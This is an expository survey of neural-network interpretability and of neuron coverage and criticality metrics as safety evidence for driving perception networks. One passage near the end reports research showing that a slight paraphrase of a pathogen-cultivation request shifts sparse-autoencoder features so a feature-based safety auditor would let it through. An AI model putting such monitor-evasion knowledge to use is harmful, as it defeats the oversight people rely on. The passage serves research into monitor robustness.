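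*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes what looks like superposition in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. One of its neurons detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, instead of keeping a pure car detector. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves neurons, and that later layers can still recover the information about dogs as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together. Dogs and cars often appear together in a street, so a network for driving might have to allocate its neurons differently.

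### Whether neurons match concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well single neurons line up with things that people can name. They assembled a set of images in which people had outlined objects, parts of objects, materials and textures, and they tested every neuron in a layer against 1,197 such concepts. For each neuron, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent. They then compared this region $M$ with the region $L$ that people had labelled, across the whole dataset:

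$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

The ratio, intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if the ratio exceeded 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a neuron marked 100 pixels, a head covered 100 pixels and the two shared only 8, the ratio would be 8/192, or about 0.042, and the neuron would count as a head detector.

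They had human raters check the labels on a version of AlexNet, a 2012 network design, that they had trained to recognise kinds of place. In its last convolutional layer, raters agreed with earlier human descriptions of 194 of the 256 neurons. For those 194, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the labels people had written. In the first layer, where neurons respond to simple patterns for which the dataset had few words, raters accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels.

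The paper's most informative experiment was a random rotation, which replaced each of the 256 neurons with a weighted mixture of all of them. The next layer could undo the mixing, so the network's outputs stayed exactly the same, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80 per cent. Training had therefore lined some concepts up with single neurons. If concepts lay in directions unrelated to the neurons, mixing would have changed which concepts matched but not how many. Since the outputs did not change, a network can perform equally well without that alignment. Mixing one pure person neuron and one pure pole neuron in this way produces the neurons in the person-and-pole example.

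The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two tests for whether part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. He finds the results of *Network Dissection* unimpressive on the first test, because even the best examples reach a ratio of only about 0.3, and only a small fraction of the neurons in ResNet, the network with the most matches, pass the 0.04 threshold. As many as 37 neurons in ResNet match the single concept "airplane".

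The method partly explains the low ratios. Because $M$ covers only about 0.5 per cent of all positions, a neuron that fired only on buildings could not score much above 0.1 if buildings filled 5 per cent of the dataset. The 37 airplane neurons are better evidence for Freiesleben, since they suggest that information about a concept is often spread across neurons even when single neurons match it.

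### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons match no single concept. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The images they generated to activate it as strongly as possible contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no sign of a subtle property common to all three. Such neurons make it much harder to trace a computation through the network. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships, which nobody can examine separately. The same group has argued more strongly than most for studying single neurons, but its paper *Curve Detectors* states that not every neuron is meaningful.

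A neuron can also appear to have one meaning when it does not. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a Google language model by the usual method of finding the inputs that activate a neuron most. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about events on particular dates, such as an air battle in September 1940. Among sentences from novels, they were about people pulling out a document or taking a business card from a pocket. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have confidently mislabelled the neuron.

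To find out how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how each set was chosen. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that came from neurons and in 14 per cent of the sets drawn at random. Across the four text collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82 per cent of cases.

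That last figure need not contradict the rotation experiment, in which mixing the neurons destroyed most matches, because the two teams used different kinds of network and measured different things. Bau and colleagues compared a neuron's strongest responses with labels across a whole dataset, whereas the annotators saw only ten sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each text collection also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the far end differ from one collection to the next. A pattern among a neuron's ten strongest examples is therefore weak evidence of how it responds to other text.

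BERT did contain some stable directions. For 1.9 per cent of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the neuron's range in all four collections. By chance, about 1.7 per cent of pairs would show a steady trend in one collection, and almost none would in all four.

Bolukbasi and colleagues left images for future work, but the same risk could arise in driving. If an engineer examined a neuron only on recordings from one city in summer, its strongest responses might all be to pedestrians. In another city, they might be to something else. The data used to explain a neuron, like the data used to train the network, may therefore not cover the conditions in which the system is used.

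### What happens when researchers remove neurons

Matching a concept says nothing about whether the rest of the network uses the neuron. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on networks for handwritten digits, for very small photographs and for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of object. They measured each neuron's selectivity as

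$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class it responds to most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. They then fixed one neuron at a time to zero (an ablation) and recorded how much worse the network became.

Highly selective neurons mattered no more than others. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In the network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to do less harm, mostly because of the early layers. The team also trained 200 networks on the same photographs. The five that did best on new images were less affected by the removal of many neurons than the five that did worst.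 Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons may be misleading. They had measured selectivity for whole classes, such as "cat", and noted that the result might not hold for features, such as "whiskers".

But the drop in a network's overall accuracy is a poor measure of what a neuron does. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on each class separately. They removed a neuron that responded to beds from a version of AlexNet that distinguished 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. An average loss of 0.2 points over 365 classes of equal size is 73 points in total, and these two classes account for 38 of them. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy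 on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percentage points. Chance inflates that share slightly, because the share is based on each neuron's largest drop across 365 classes. But chance would not explain why the bed neuron mattered for recognising bedrooms.

Neither team tested a pedestrian detector, but the same thing could happen in one. A neuron might be essential for detecting wheelchair users even if removing it barely changed the average miss rate. An engineer who ranked neurons by how much their removal raised that average would overlook it.

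Zhou and colleagues also removed neurons in groups. Removing the five neurons that mattered most for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, which is most of the accuracy the network had. Removing randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference. The information about a class was therefore spread out, but mainly over a dozen or so neurons in a layer of 256. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some neurons mattered for most classes, others for particular classes, and some not at all. The conference abstract *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that the circuits for different categories shared anything from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent of their parts.

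Freiesleben reads the results of Zhou and colleagues as a failure of his second test. He puts the typical loss for a class at about 8 per cent and expects that removing all 37 airplane neurons from ResNet would only slightly impair its recognition of aeroplanes. He cites no experiment on those 37 neurons, and the large loss from removing ten well-chosen neurons in AlexNet makes his expectation doubtful. His main conclusion, that networks probably do not store human concepts in single neurons, does not depend on this expectation. He accepts that networks may learn some human concepts and store them spread across neurons.

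### A circuit that people could rebuild

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are the most thoroughly described group of neurons working together. These neurons, in an early layer, respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues collected several kinds of evidence that the neurons detect curves. Photographs that strongly activate a detector contain curves at the expected angle. The detectors respond in the same way to drawn curves, but only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. When the researchers gradually rotated an image, one detector stopped responding as the next became active.

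They could also read the mechanism from the weights. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each simple curve detector in an earlier layer to each curve detector in this one. When the two detectors have similar angles, the positive weights form a curve, and the later neuron adds up short pieces of curve along it. When they have opposing angles, the weights are negative and suppress the response. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then used what they had learned to build an artificial copy, setting its weights by hand. On drawn curves, its responses approximated those of the original neurons across a range of radii and angles, although it handled colours and textures less well.

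The curve circuit shows that some forms of holistic behaviour can be understood. Several neurons share the information about a curve whose angle falls between the angles they each detect, and the effect of one input depends on whether another suppresses it. People still understood the mechanism well enough to rebuild it. Interactions deeper in the network can also be understood. Olah and colleagues traced separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The two pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way.

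These results have gaps that matter for safety. Olah and colleagues could not rule out that some rare images activate a curve detector for another reason, and they did not understand the role of many small weights. Curves are also unusually easy to test, because a researcher can draw every curve of interest by varying a few quantities such as radius and angle. That comes close to a complete specification, but no such set of quantities covers every way a pedestrian can look.

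### Which cues a decision weighs

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a network could combine so many cues that no short explanation would cover them. The cues may also differ from those people would choose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many organisations, cites work showing that image networks rely on texture more than people do, for example by recognising elephants from their hide instead of their shape. Other networks recognised a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it up. Freiesleben gives the example of a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

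He also discusses a well-known altered photograph in which noise too faint for people to see makes a network mistake a panda for a gibbon. He argues that the animal's shape should have overruled any gibbon-like texture. The network may have registered the shape but given it too little weight. Similarly, an engineer who confirmed that a detector contained a good "head" neuron would still not know how much weight the detector gives a visible head when the background resembles a road sign.

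These examples show that networks use unexpected cues, but not how many cues a typical decision involves. A classifier that relies mostly on snow is less holistic than one that weighs ears, muzzle and fur, and it is also worse. Weighing several cues is therefore hardly a defect in a pedestrian detector, which should still work when a coat hides someone's legs.

### Units larger than a neuron

Polysemanticity has the firmest support of the four claims, provided it means many neurons, not all. Researchers have found it in vision and language networks by several methods. The evidence for spread is also good, although the ablations in AlexNet suggest that it is often limited to a modest number of neurons. Some interaction follows from the activation function $\max(0, \cdot)$, because a neuron outputs zero when other inputs push it below zero. How much this matters has to be measured for each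 circuit. Cue weighing is plausible for most recognition tasks, but nobody in this literature has measured its extent.

Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not divide naturally into the parts their designers specified. Single neurons have several meanings, and so do attention heads, the units in many newer networks that pass information between positions in the input. Whole layers are too coarse a unit, and some information in language models may extend across several layers. This is a serious problem for explaining a network neuron by neuron, but it does not show that a network has no readable parts. In the person-and-pole example, two simple combinations of the neurons were clear even though each neuron alone was misleading.

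Researchers have found such combinations in trained networks too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, which found that many neurons in several language models were polysemantic, but that combinations of a few neurons recovered concepts cleanly. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to that network's early layers. It reports additional curve detectors that had not been found by examining single neurons and that filled gaps in the known family. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into features with a clearer meaning. Both results concern selected examples, so they show that clean larger units exist, but not that these units account for most of what a network does.

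Better units would not remove every difficulty either. With the litter bin added to the person and the pole, each object has its own well-defined direction, and an engineer could list all three correctly. The bin would still score 0.6 as a person, because that error comes from the angle between the bin's direction and the person's, not from what either direction represents.

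## Tests on single neurons as safety evidence

Engineers can test a neuron without knowing what it represents. They can record which neurons a set of test images activates, or switch neurons off one at a time and measure how much worse the output gets. Both methods are adapted from established ways of testing ordinary software and produce numbers that an assessor could file as evidence.

### What a covered line of code means

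Suppose the braking program from the earlier MC/DC example also uses radar. The car must brake when it is moving faster than 5 km/h and either the camera or the front radar reports an obstacle. The program sets "brake" to false, then sets it to true if the condition *fast and (camera or radar)* holds. Three common measures of structural coverage ask for increasingly thorough tests:

- *Statement coverage* requires the tests to run every statement. One test is enough here, with the car moving and the camera reporting an obstacle.
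- *Branch coverage* requires every decision to come out both ways, which adds a test with the car moving on a clear road.
- *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), under which each condition must change the decision by itself, adds a test in which only the radar reports an obstacle, and one in which the camera reports an obstacle but the car is standing still.

MC/DC therefore needs four tests here, although the three conditions have eight combinations. If the programmer typed the name of the rear radar by mistake, the tests for statement and branch coverage would still pass. The test with only the front radar would fail, because the car would not brake as required. The tester includes that case to satisfy MC/DC and takes the expected result from the requirement.

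Code that no test reaches is also informative. Either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose, and an engineer can find out which because somebody wrote the code to do a particular job. Full coverage still proves little on its own. If the programmer had forgotten to write code for the radar, the tests could have reached full coverage without a radar test.

These measures are nearly useless for the code that runs a neural network, because much the same lines of multiplication and addition process every image. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). They compared it with code coverage on ten random test inputs and judged it a much better measure of how thorough the tests were.

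### Counting active neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test input:

$$\text{NC}(T, t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ is the set of test inputs, and $\text{out}(n, x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, usually rescaled from 0 to 1 within each layer. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats the measure as the counterpart of statement coverage.

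The DeepXplore algorithm takes several networks built for the same task and alters an image, within limits set by the user, to make the networks disagree and to activate inactive neurons. If two networks give different answers, at least one is wrong, so the method can find errors without a specification or a label. The full set of 10,000 ordinary test images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks.

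DeepGauge, by Ma and colleagues, refined the count. *TensorFuzz* (2018) explains that one DeepGauge measure divides the range of values each neuron took during training into $k$ sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts activations outside set bounds. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Sun, Huang and colleagues, adapted MC/DC itself. In one version, described in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), the tests must show that a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. Two neighbouring layers of 256 neurons each contain 65,536 such pairs.

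A four-neuron network shows what the basic measure can miss. Suppose the coverage threshold is 0.5 and the network reports a pedestrian when the score $n_1 + n_3 - n_2$ exceeds 1.

| Image | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | $n_4$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at noon | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Empty street at noon | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Pedestrian at night | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

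The pedestrian at noon activates neurons 1 and 3, and the empty street activates neurons 2 and 4. These two daytime images together give 100 per cent coverage, and the network gets both right. It misses the pedestrian at night, but adding the night image to the tests would not change the coverage, so a tool that keeps only images that raise coverage would discard it.

DeepGauge's sections do somewhat better. With five equal sections per neuron, the daytime images reach 8 of the 20 sections, and the night image adds two more. But other daytime images could also fill those two. Five images can fill all 20 sections if each neuron falls in a different section for each image, yet they cover only 5 of the four neurons' $5^4 = 625$ joint combinations. Because the measure counts each neuron's sections separately, it does not show whether the tests included the combination that a dark street produces.

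The more basic difference from the radar example is that nobody has specified when neuron 3 should be active. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) motivates neuron coverage by analogy with software, saying that tests are more likely to find faulty code if they cover more statements. A statement is faulty if it doesn't do what it is meant to do, but a neuron has no assigned function to compare its activation with. Testers can check only the network's final output, and for that they need a label or a second network that gives a different output.

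The percentage also depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured coverage for a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. The same unaltered test images covered 78 per cent of its neurons at a threshold of 0, 13 per cent at 0.2, and 0.7 per cent at 0.75. An assessor could not judge from any one of these figures how well the network had been tested.

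### Whether higher coverage exposes more faults

A measure with no clear meaning could still be useful if tests with higher coverage found more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on six networks that classified handwritten digits or small photographs and two that predicted steering angles. They started from sets of 100 images and ran two standard attack algorithms, which make small changes to an image to mislead the network. They added to both attacks a term that rewards even activity across the neurons of a layer and so tends to raise coverage. Varying the weight of that term from zero to 100,000, along with other settings, produced 2,095 test sets.

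For each set, they measured coverage and how often the altered images misled the network, then calculated the correlation between the two for every combination of network, attack and coverage threshold. Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only 2 were strongly positive (0.7 or more), both from the same digit network under the same attack. For the steering networks, no correlation was larger than 0.45 in either direction.

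They also used two automatic scores to check whether the altered images still looked natural, and they checked whether the network's answers were spread evenly over the possible outputs. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with naturalness in 1 of 64 results and a negative one in 44. It had a strong positive correlation with an even spread of answers in 3 results and a negative one in 21.

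The design explains part of this outcome. An attack that also has to raise coverage has less freedom to mislead the network, and the average success rate fell from 65 to 35 per cent as the weight of the added term increased. The experiment is therefore good evidence against generating tests by maximising coverage. It is weaker evidence about whether a set of ordinary road recordings with higher coverage would reveal more faults than a set with lower coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against making neuron coverage the objective, though they do not call it useless. They note that researchers have also questioned whether code coverage predicts the discovery of defects in ordinary software.

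Earlier work had reported that tests with high coverage found faults. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that these faults were probably found because the tests searched for misleading images, not because they had high coverage. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples (images altered to mislead the network) throughout the space of possible activations, which fine-grained coverage measures divide into many small cells. Natural images were very sparse in this space. A search for misleading images will therefore succeed almost anywhere, whether or not it also tries to reach new cells.

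*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) summarises an experiment by Yan and colleagues that fits this explanation. They generated images with a coverage-driven tool and retrained networks on them. The networks' quality did not improve in line with coverage, and the tool was less effective than a standard attack.

Most of this evidence, favourable and unfavourable, counts adversarial examples as the faults. A pedestrian on an unlit road, by contrast, is an ordinary image that the training data may have represented poorly. Researchers have largely not tested how well coverage predicts the discovery of such cases, so a manufacturer could not cite these studies to support a coverage figure.

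### Measures for groups of neurons

Some researchers have responded by measuring neurons jointly, which makes sense if networks spread information over many of them. *NPC* (2022) identifies a path for each input, made up of the most relevant neurons in every layer, and tests the choice by masking them. In one network, masking the whole path changed the answer for between 89 and 99 per cent of inputs, depending on how much of the relevance the path was set to include. This is better evidence of relevance than a threshold on single activations, but a path, like a single neuron, has no requirement of its own.

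Yuan and colleagues proposed a more elaborate measure in 2023 under the name Neural Coverage, or NLC. It considers how the activations in a layer vary together across the test set. For a layer of $m$ neurons, the formula is

$$\text{NLC}_{\text{layer}} = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} |\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)|$$

where the covariance $\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)$ is large and positive if two neurons rise and fall together, and large and negative if one rises as the other falls. With $i = j$ it is the variance of a single neuron. The values for all layers are then added up. The measure needs no threshold, and Yuan and colleagues reported that it outperformed earlier criteria.

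Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that NLC is not a proper coverage measure, because adding a test can lower it. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still included. Yuan and colleagues had avoided this by counting a test only if it raises the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The final value is 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first, but 100 if +10 and −10 do. In experiments with real networks, the order changed the value by up to 10.42 per cent.

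The four-neuron network has the same problem. The two daytime images give an NLC of 0.09. Adding the night image of the pedestrian lowers it to about 0.06, because the night activations lie closer to the average than the daytime ones. A tester who kept only images that raise the NLC would discard the one image that exposes the fault.

Kim and colleagues add that NLC has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing, and that a single layer can dominate the total. They also dispute the assumption, which Yuan and colleagues used to judge NLC, that a set of adversarial images should score higher than a set of ordinary ones. A test set made up entirely of rare cases may expose many faults but still have poor coverage, because it leaves most normal driving untested. They suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which better reflects how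 widely the activations spread, but concede that the main problems would remain. They think NLC could still be useful for comparing test sets and guiding automatic test generation if the problem of falling values can be solved.

A team also has to measure coverage again whenever it retrains its network, because the neurons have changed. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point to this extra work in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* and recommend combining coverage measures with others that do not depend on the network's structure. For example, a count of test images by lighting and type of road user would have shown at once that the four-neuron network had never been tested at night.

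### Switching neurons off one at a time

Neurons' Criticality Analysis comes from ARRK Engineering, a German supplier of automotive engineering services, and the University of West Bohemia. It is based on software criticality analysis, in which engineers trace a signal from the actuator back to the sensor and mark every module whose failure alone could be fatal. *Neural Criticality* (Diviš and Hrúz, 2021) applies the same idea to the neurons of an image network.

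They mask a neuron by setting all of its weights to zero, run the network on an image again, and compare the two results. Let $p$ be the original confidence in the correct class and $p'$ the confidence after masking. If another class wins after masking, let $q$ be the confidence in that class. The criticality is then

$$c = \begin{cases} p - p' & \text{if the answer is still correct} \\ 1/(1 - q) & \text{if another class wins and } q < 0.5 \\ 2 & \text{if another class wins and } q \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

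For example, if confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the criticality is 0.2. If another class wins with a confidence of 0.4, the criticality is about 1.67. Any value above 1 means that masking the neuron changed the answer. Users can set a threshold $\tau$ below which a loss of confidence counts as zero. Some neurons have negative scores because the network becomes more confident in the right answer without them. Diviš and Hrúz call these neurons anti-critical.

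The tests covered four networks that others had trained to classify everyday photographs. They used 150 images from each of two classes, "street sign" and "mountain bike", and included only images for which the network's confidence in the correct class was above 0.8. Masking each filter in turn on every image takes 1.5 million runs per class for a network with 10,000 filters.

In VGG16, an older and simpler design, no neuron mattered much on average. ResNet50V2 had slightly higher scores in a few early layers. In MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, which save computation by passing information through narrow layers, several neurons had average scores above 1, so losing one filter could make the network misclassify a mountain bike. To check the scores, Diviš and Hrúz masked the highest-ranked neurons one at a time and measured accuracy. Accuracy fell substantially only in those two networks, and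 in MobileNetV2 it had recovered to about 80 per cent by roughly the fiftieth neuron on the list.

*Neural Criticality Metric for Object Detection Deep Neural Networks* (Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz, 2022) extended the score to networks that also locate objects, which is closer to what a car needs. On COCO, a general collection of photographs, removing a single neuron could significantly improve or worsen both the classification and the position of the bounding boxes.

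### What a criticality score can support

Diviš and Hrúz present criticality as a possible safety metric. They note that ISO 26262 and the early version of ISO 21448 define no validation process or metrics for such networks, and that they knew of no equivalent of MC/DC or software criticality analysis for them. They propose that hazard and risk assessment should justify the threshold $\tau$, which they set to zero in their experiments. ARRK Engineering makes bolder claims in *Blackbox neural network*, which describes a tool for "standardized validation" and promises a "reliable statement" about how important or harmful each neuron is for correct recognition. Butcher (2021) repeated these claims in the trade press in *Convolutional Neural Networks*. None of these sources names a requirement of ISO 26262 that a criticality score would satisfy.

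The method does fit well with the part of that standard that deals with faults. If a memory error wipes out a filter, it matters whether the network can still recognise a cyclist. Diviš and Hrúz suggest storing the weights of critical neurons twice and comparing the copies, or checking whether those neurons' outputs are plausible. Their scores indicate where such protection would be most worthwhile. But the analysis covers only one kind of fault, and a memory error can also make a weight far too large. Diviš and Hrúz left out other kinds because there would have been too many combinations.

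The scores are much less informative about a network that runs without faults and still mistakes a person for a road sign. A high score shows that the network relied on a neuron for these images, which may be appropriate. A low score is even harder to interpret. If either of two neurons can compensate for the loss of the other, masking only one changes nothing, and both appear unimportant. A neuron that scores zero on mountain bikes may still be essential for another class, as Zhou and colleagues' bed neuron was for bedrooms.

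The choice of images limits the conclusions further. Diviš and Hrúz selected images that the network already recognised with confidence, which excludes the dark, blurred and half-hidden cases that cause most concern. The bound explained earlier for test frames requires images drawn at random from the conditions of use. If masking a neuron never changed the answer on 150 such images, the bound would put the rate of changed answers on others below about 2 per cent. The results also differed on adversarial images. Diviš and Hrúz had expected critical neurons alone to make such attacks possible, but masking those neurons generally did not restore the right answers, although masking a few did raise accuracy.

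Since the score is based on correct answers, it also leaves out whatever the network cannot recognise. A detector that misses every pedestrian at night could still have low criticality throughout, because it would have no correct detections of them to lose.

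## Whether explanations of parts add up to a claim about the whole

Coverage figures and criticality scores do not show what a neuron does. Suppose an engineer discovers that one neuron in a pedestrian detector responds to kerbs and raises the pedestrian score. According to the composition premise, even a long list of such explanations would not support a claim about the safety of the whole network. Whether this premise is true depends on how good the explanations are and which claim the engineer wants to support.

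### Faithful and complete explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what a part does, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. The explanation of the kerb neuron could be faithful but incomplete, because the neuron also responds to the edges of zebra crossings. A list of explanations could also describe every neuron on it correctly but omit another neuron that cancels their effect.

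In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's, layer by layer.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) includes a toy network that shows how much explanations of the parts can differ from an explanation of the whole. The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It combines the outputs of six parts by "exclusive or", written $\oplus$, which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1.

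Part 1 outputs $x_2$, parts 2 and 3 both output $x_1$, parts 4 and 5 both output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and part 6 always outputs 0. Two equal values cancel under "exclusive or", so parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5. The network therefore outputs $x_2$.

Part 1 alone gives the right output for all four possible inputs. So do parts 2 and 4 together, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. These two explanations share no parts, and we cannot choose between them by comparing outputs. Both are also incomplete. If a memory error set part 1 to zero, the network would always output 0, which someone who attributed the output to parts 2 and 4 would not expect. If the error set part 2 to zero instead, the output would become $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which someone who attributed the output to part 1 would not expect.

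An explanation can also match a network on the inputs researchers tried and fail on others. Many explanations of language models describe a simpler stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder, trained to reproduce the model's activations. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how stable these descriptions are when a sentence is reworded. In their opening example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for pathogens. After a slight paraphrase, the most active features concern workplace culture, and a safety auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

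For the autoencoders of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, replacing one word with a synonym left about 8 or 9 of the 20 most active features unchanged in the worst layer. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 2 of the 20 remained. The autoencoders don't account for all of this change, since GPT-2's own prediction of the next word changed for 21 per cent of the single-synonym replacements.

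Ladner and Althoff also calculated guaranteed limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the original within a region around each sentence. The gap grew in later layers, arguably until the features could no longer be meaningfully interpreted. Training one autoencoder to account for this limit reduced it by about 90 per cent. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that no input in the region would displace them.

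### One failure, or none at all

One good example is enough to establish that this network relies on a wrong cue, because that is an existence claim. The claim that no input in this environment causes a miss is universal. In the notation used earlier for partial specifications, it means that $A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$ holds for every input $i$, so a single input that meets the assumptions $A$ but lacks the property $G$ refutes it.

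Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian when its score exceeds 0.6. The engineer has found that a visible body adds 0.5 and a kerb beside it adds 0.4. A person at the kerb gets 0.9 from these two features, but the same person in the middle of the lane gets only 0.5, so the detector will miss them unless other parts of the network add more than 0.1. The engineer can collect frames of people in mid-lane and check. If the detector misses them, the engineer has shown that this failure exists, even though nobody has explained the rest of the network.

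For the universal claim, write the score as

$$s(i) = e(i) + r(i)$$

where $e(i)$ is what the explained parts contribute and $r(i)$ is what everything else contributes. Suppose retraining has removed the problem with kerbs, and $e(i)$ is now at least 0.9 whenever a pedestrian is in view. A miss can still occur if $r(i)$ is −0.3 or lower. Explaining ten more neurons does not exclude this while thousands of unexplained ones could still add up to −0.3. A proof that $r(i)$ never falls below −0.2 would exclude it, and such a proof would not have to explain what any of those thousands of neurons mean.

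The composition premise is therefore correct about a list of explanations alone, however long. But a list combined with a limit on everything it omits can support a universal claim. The assumption about $e(i)$ would be just as hard to prove, because it covers every frame that shows a pedestrian, and nobody can express that condition in pixel values.

Failing to find more wrong cues is weak evidence that none remain, because nobody knows how many parts a search would have to cover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the risks of using interpretability for safety.

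### Compression and rare cases

In a May 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can get from partial explanations to complete ones. They compare networks with human intuition. A driver often cannot say why they chose one parking space over another, because too many small influences played a part. They also note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that single parts reveal less than how the parts are organised.

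Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly argue that an explanation short enough to grasp leaves out the rare cases in which accidents happen. They say that much of a network's size goes to handling cases that no simple rule gets right, and that if a short text could capture what the network does, a far smaller network could probably have done the same job. Searching for explanations may also make people worse at noticing these rare cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Bob Rehder of New York University, who wrote that explaining leads learners to look for general patterns and may cause them to overlook exceptions.

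Suppose a camera delivers 10 frames a second, and a short explanation correctly predicts the detector's output on 99.9 per cent of them. An hour of driving contains 36,000 frames, so 36 remain unexplained. If those 36 are isolated, a car at 50 km/h travels only 1.4 metres during each one, which a tracker can easily bridge. But frames are not independent, so the 36 could also form a single stretch of 3.6 seconds, in which the car travels 50 metres.

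Most unexplained frames are also harmless. The detector may have found the pedestrian for a reason the explanation omits, or there may have been nobody near the car. If one unexplained frame in 10,000 involved danger, a single car would encounter a dangerous one about every 280 hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would encounter about 36 a day.

That estimate assumes that dangerous frames are no more likely than others to be unexplained, which Hendrycks and Hiscott dispute. If one frame in 100,000 is dangerous, an explanation that fails on every dangerous frame loses only 0.001 percentage points of its score, so it could still average 99.9 per cent. The commentary does not measure how much more often real explanations fail on dangerous frames than on others.

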